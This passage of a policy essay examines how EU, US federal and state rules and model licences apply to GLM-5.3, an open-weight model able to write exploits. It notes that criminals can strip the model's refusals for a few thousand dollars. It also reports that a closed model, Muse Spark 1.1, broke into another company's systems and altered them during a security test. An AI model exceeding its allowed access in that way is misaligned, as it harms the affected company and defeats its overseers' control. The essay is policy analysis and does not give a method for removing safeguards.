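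A developer could make a hold on a model's release more useful by tying it to repairs. For example, it could wait until maintainers had fixed 90% of the serious flaws the model found, with a limit of perhaps six months so that one inactive project couldn't block the release. This is difficult because a rival may publish a similar model while the developer waits.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, and its recital 97 counts direct downloads as one way of doing so. It therefore covers Z.ai. (De Gregorio cites drafts of the Act, so the article numbers here differ from some of his.)

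Article 53 sets basic duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from only the first two duties.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 then requires the developer, whether or not the model is open, to test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

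It isn't obvious that GLM-5.3 passes the threshold. Training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time, so the number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold is:

10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion

A large developer could plausibly train on somewhat more or less than that. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so their totals differ only by the later training, but their ExploitBench scores differ by 30 percentage points. De Gregorio criticizes computing thresholds for this reason. The final Act partly addresses the problem, because Article 51 also lets the European Commission designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities.

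If GLM-5.3 falls below the threshold and the Commission doesn't designate it, Z.ai's obligations depend partly on the model's licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if it requires large users to obtain separate permission. GLM-5.3's licence requires some very large companies to pass a security review, so it may not qualify. Z.ai would then face more documentation requirements in Europe, but nothing in Article 53 concerns the model's ability to write exploits.

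If the model does pose systemic risk, the Commission has much stronger powers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, less than four weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. But a recall order can't retrieve downloaded copies. According to recital 112 of the Act, compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release, so the Commission has good reason to act before the release.

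### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers can show they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

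The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four named risks, including cyber offence. Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model contributes to the risk if it makes attacks much easier for beginners or much more damaging, for example by automatically finding flaws or writing exploits.

For each risk, the developer must define levels by what the model can do, decide in advance which are acceptable, and test which level the model has reached. Testers must try to bring out the model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it or keep the model off the market. This is close to the capability threshold that De Gregorio wanted, but companies write their own levels, and the Code sets no maximum number of exploits.

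Several of the Code's example safeguards apply to open weights, including filtering the training data and initially keeping the weights from public download. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand pressure such as fine-tuning. No current safeguard does that reliably, so a developer that took this standard seriously would struggle to justify releasing a model whose hacking ability it considered unacceptable.

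The Code also doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. Each strong open-weight release can therefore remove this requirement for some closed models.

Some of the gaps that De Gregorio identified remain. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text or images to mark the output, but someone who runs an open-weight model can switch the marking off. Article 55 requires incident reports, but Z.ai can report only the incidents it hears about. His fear of broad liability looks less serious now, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law in 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally counts as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. The parcel company would not meet that threshold, and neither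 would a criminal who removes refusals for a few hundred dollars, although criminals are unlikely to file the required documents anyway.

### US federal measures against Chinese models

Federal policy in 2026 focused more on where a model came from than on what it could do. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of using the outputs of US models to copy them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List restricts what American companies may export to a foreign company. Z.ai was already on it, under its Chinese name, Zhipu, when it released GLM-5.3. Americans could still download the model because the list doesn't restrict what Zhipu gives away.

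In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. A rule issued in November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The DeepSeek order doesn't cover Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The chip rule might slow development of Z.ai's next model, but it doesn't affect weights that people already have.

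The administration has also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* describes the idea as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid an outright ban. Airbnb, which the rule could cover, says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers. A disclosure rule might embarrass Airbnb into switching, but it would not put the same pressure on attackers, who have no customers to disclose anything to.

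### The House report of 20 November

Two Republican chairmen of US House committees proposed much wider restrictions in the Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their committees had spent seven months studying how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the developer of the programming tool Cursor) use Chinese models.

The report found that these models are popular because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may be higher, because OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

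The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* list these among them:

- Ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.
- Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Stop companies and agencies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.
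- Create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
- Test Chinese models systematically.
- Launch an American open-weight initiative.

These proposals are not law, and they mix two dangers. One is that a Chinese model inside an American company might behave badly in ways that tests miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system can have hidden faults, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. The list of models in a product would help a company know whether it has a faulty model to replace.

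The other danger is that attackers use the models to hack American companies. In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee note that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits and say that someone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Limits on what American agencies and contractors may buy would not have stopped that attacker. If the parcel company delivered for the government, it might have to stop using a Chinese model to check its code, while the criminal attacking its form could keep using the same model.

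The proposed bans also apply to weak and strong models alike. They would bar a small Qwen model from sorting customer emails under a federal contract, but allow an American model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills. The recommended American initiative would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That could reduce dependence on China, but attackers could also download any American models it produced, so the initiative would need its own rule for dangerous capabilities.

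### Federal tests, before or after release

The US government tests Chinese open-weight models, but it has published its results after the models' release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. The interval for GLM-5.3 was 20 days. Defenders can use the results to learn what to prepare for, but the results come too late to influence the developer's decision to release the weights.

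A voluntary federal programme reviews some American models earlier, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to the industry campaign that included Nvidia's July letter. He points out that, under the current rules, Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.1's successor would exempt that model from a review it could face if it were closed. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, got into another company's systems during a security test and altered them.

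MacCarthy wants the review to cover all models and become mandatory, as Amodei does, with a ban on those that fail. For a future American model, this could work much like the EU's system, because the government can reach the developer before release. For GLM-5.3, the review would come too late to prevent the release, and the government would have to enforce the ban through American websites and cloud companies.

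Only the Chinese government could easily stop Z.ai from publishing its next model. Uren reported in July that it was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and he doubts it will tolerate the release of ever more powerful hacking tools for long. Export controls could keep new weights off download sites, but they would also deprive foreign defenders of cheap models.

### California and New York

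State laws mainly require developers to be transparent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Deployment under the law includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so developers who publish weights still have these duties.

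SB 53 treats hacking as a catastrophic risk only if a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the incident either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A person who used a model's exploit to rob the parcel company would fall far below those thresholds. The law also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it has no equivalent requirement for weights they intend to give away.

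New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law and has the same revenue threshold. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law sets a level of hacking ability above which a developer must keep its weights private.

GLM-5.3 almost certainly falls outside both laws. By the same arithmetic as for the EU's threshold, its training would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A model can therefore match one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release and still be trained with too little computation to fall under the rules on frontier models. If the laws did apply, Z.ai would have to publish its safety plans and report incidents, but it could still release the weights.

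### What download sites and hosts can do

Once weights are public, a government can most easily regulate the companies that distribute and run them. MacCarthy argues that attackers would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service, and that an American ban could cover both. He accepts that foreign services are harder to regulate and hopes for an agreement with China.

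A ban would probably deter some opportunists, who would lose convenient downloads and cheap rented access. It would do less to stop a criminal group, because people who already have GLM-5.3's compressed versions can pass them on using a few disks, and Chinese sites wouldn't have to comply. Honest companies would comply, so the ban could limit defenders more than attackers.

Z.ai's licence is another way to control hosts. Cornelißen and *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it) both report that a company offering the model as a service, with revenue above $10 billion in twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best monitoring already, and exempts smaller hosts, where an attacker is more likely to go unnoticed. It also doesn't apply to GLM-5.3-Flash,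 a smaller version released under the permissive MIT licence.

A narrower rule could let any host offer GLM-5.3 if it filters exploit writing and checks the identity of customers who want the filters removed. The parcel company could then rent the model to check its code, and a penetration tester could apply for full access. De Gregorio wanted this kind of control, but it would work only on rented copies, so its value depends on how many attackers can't or won't run the model themselves.
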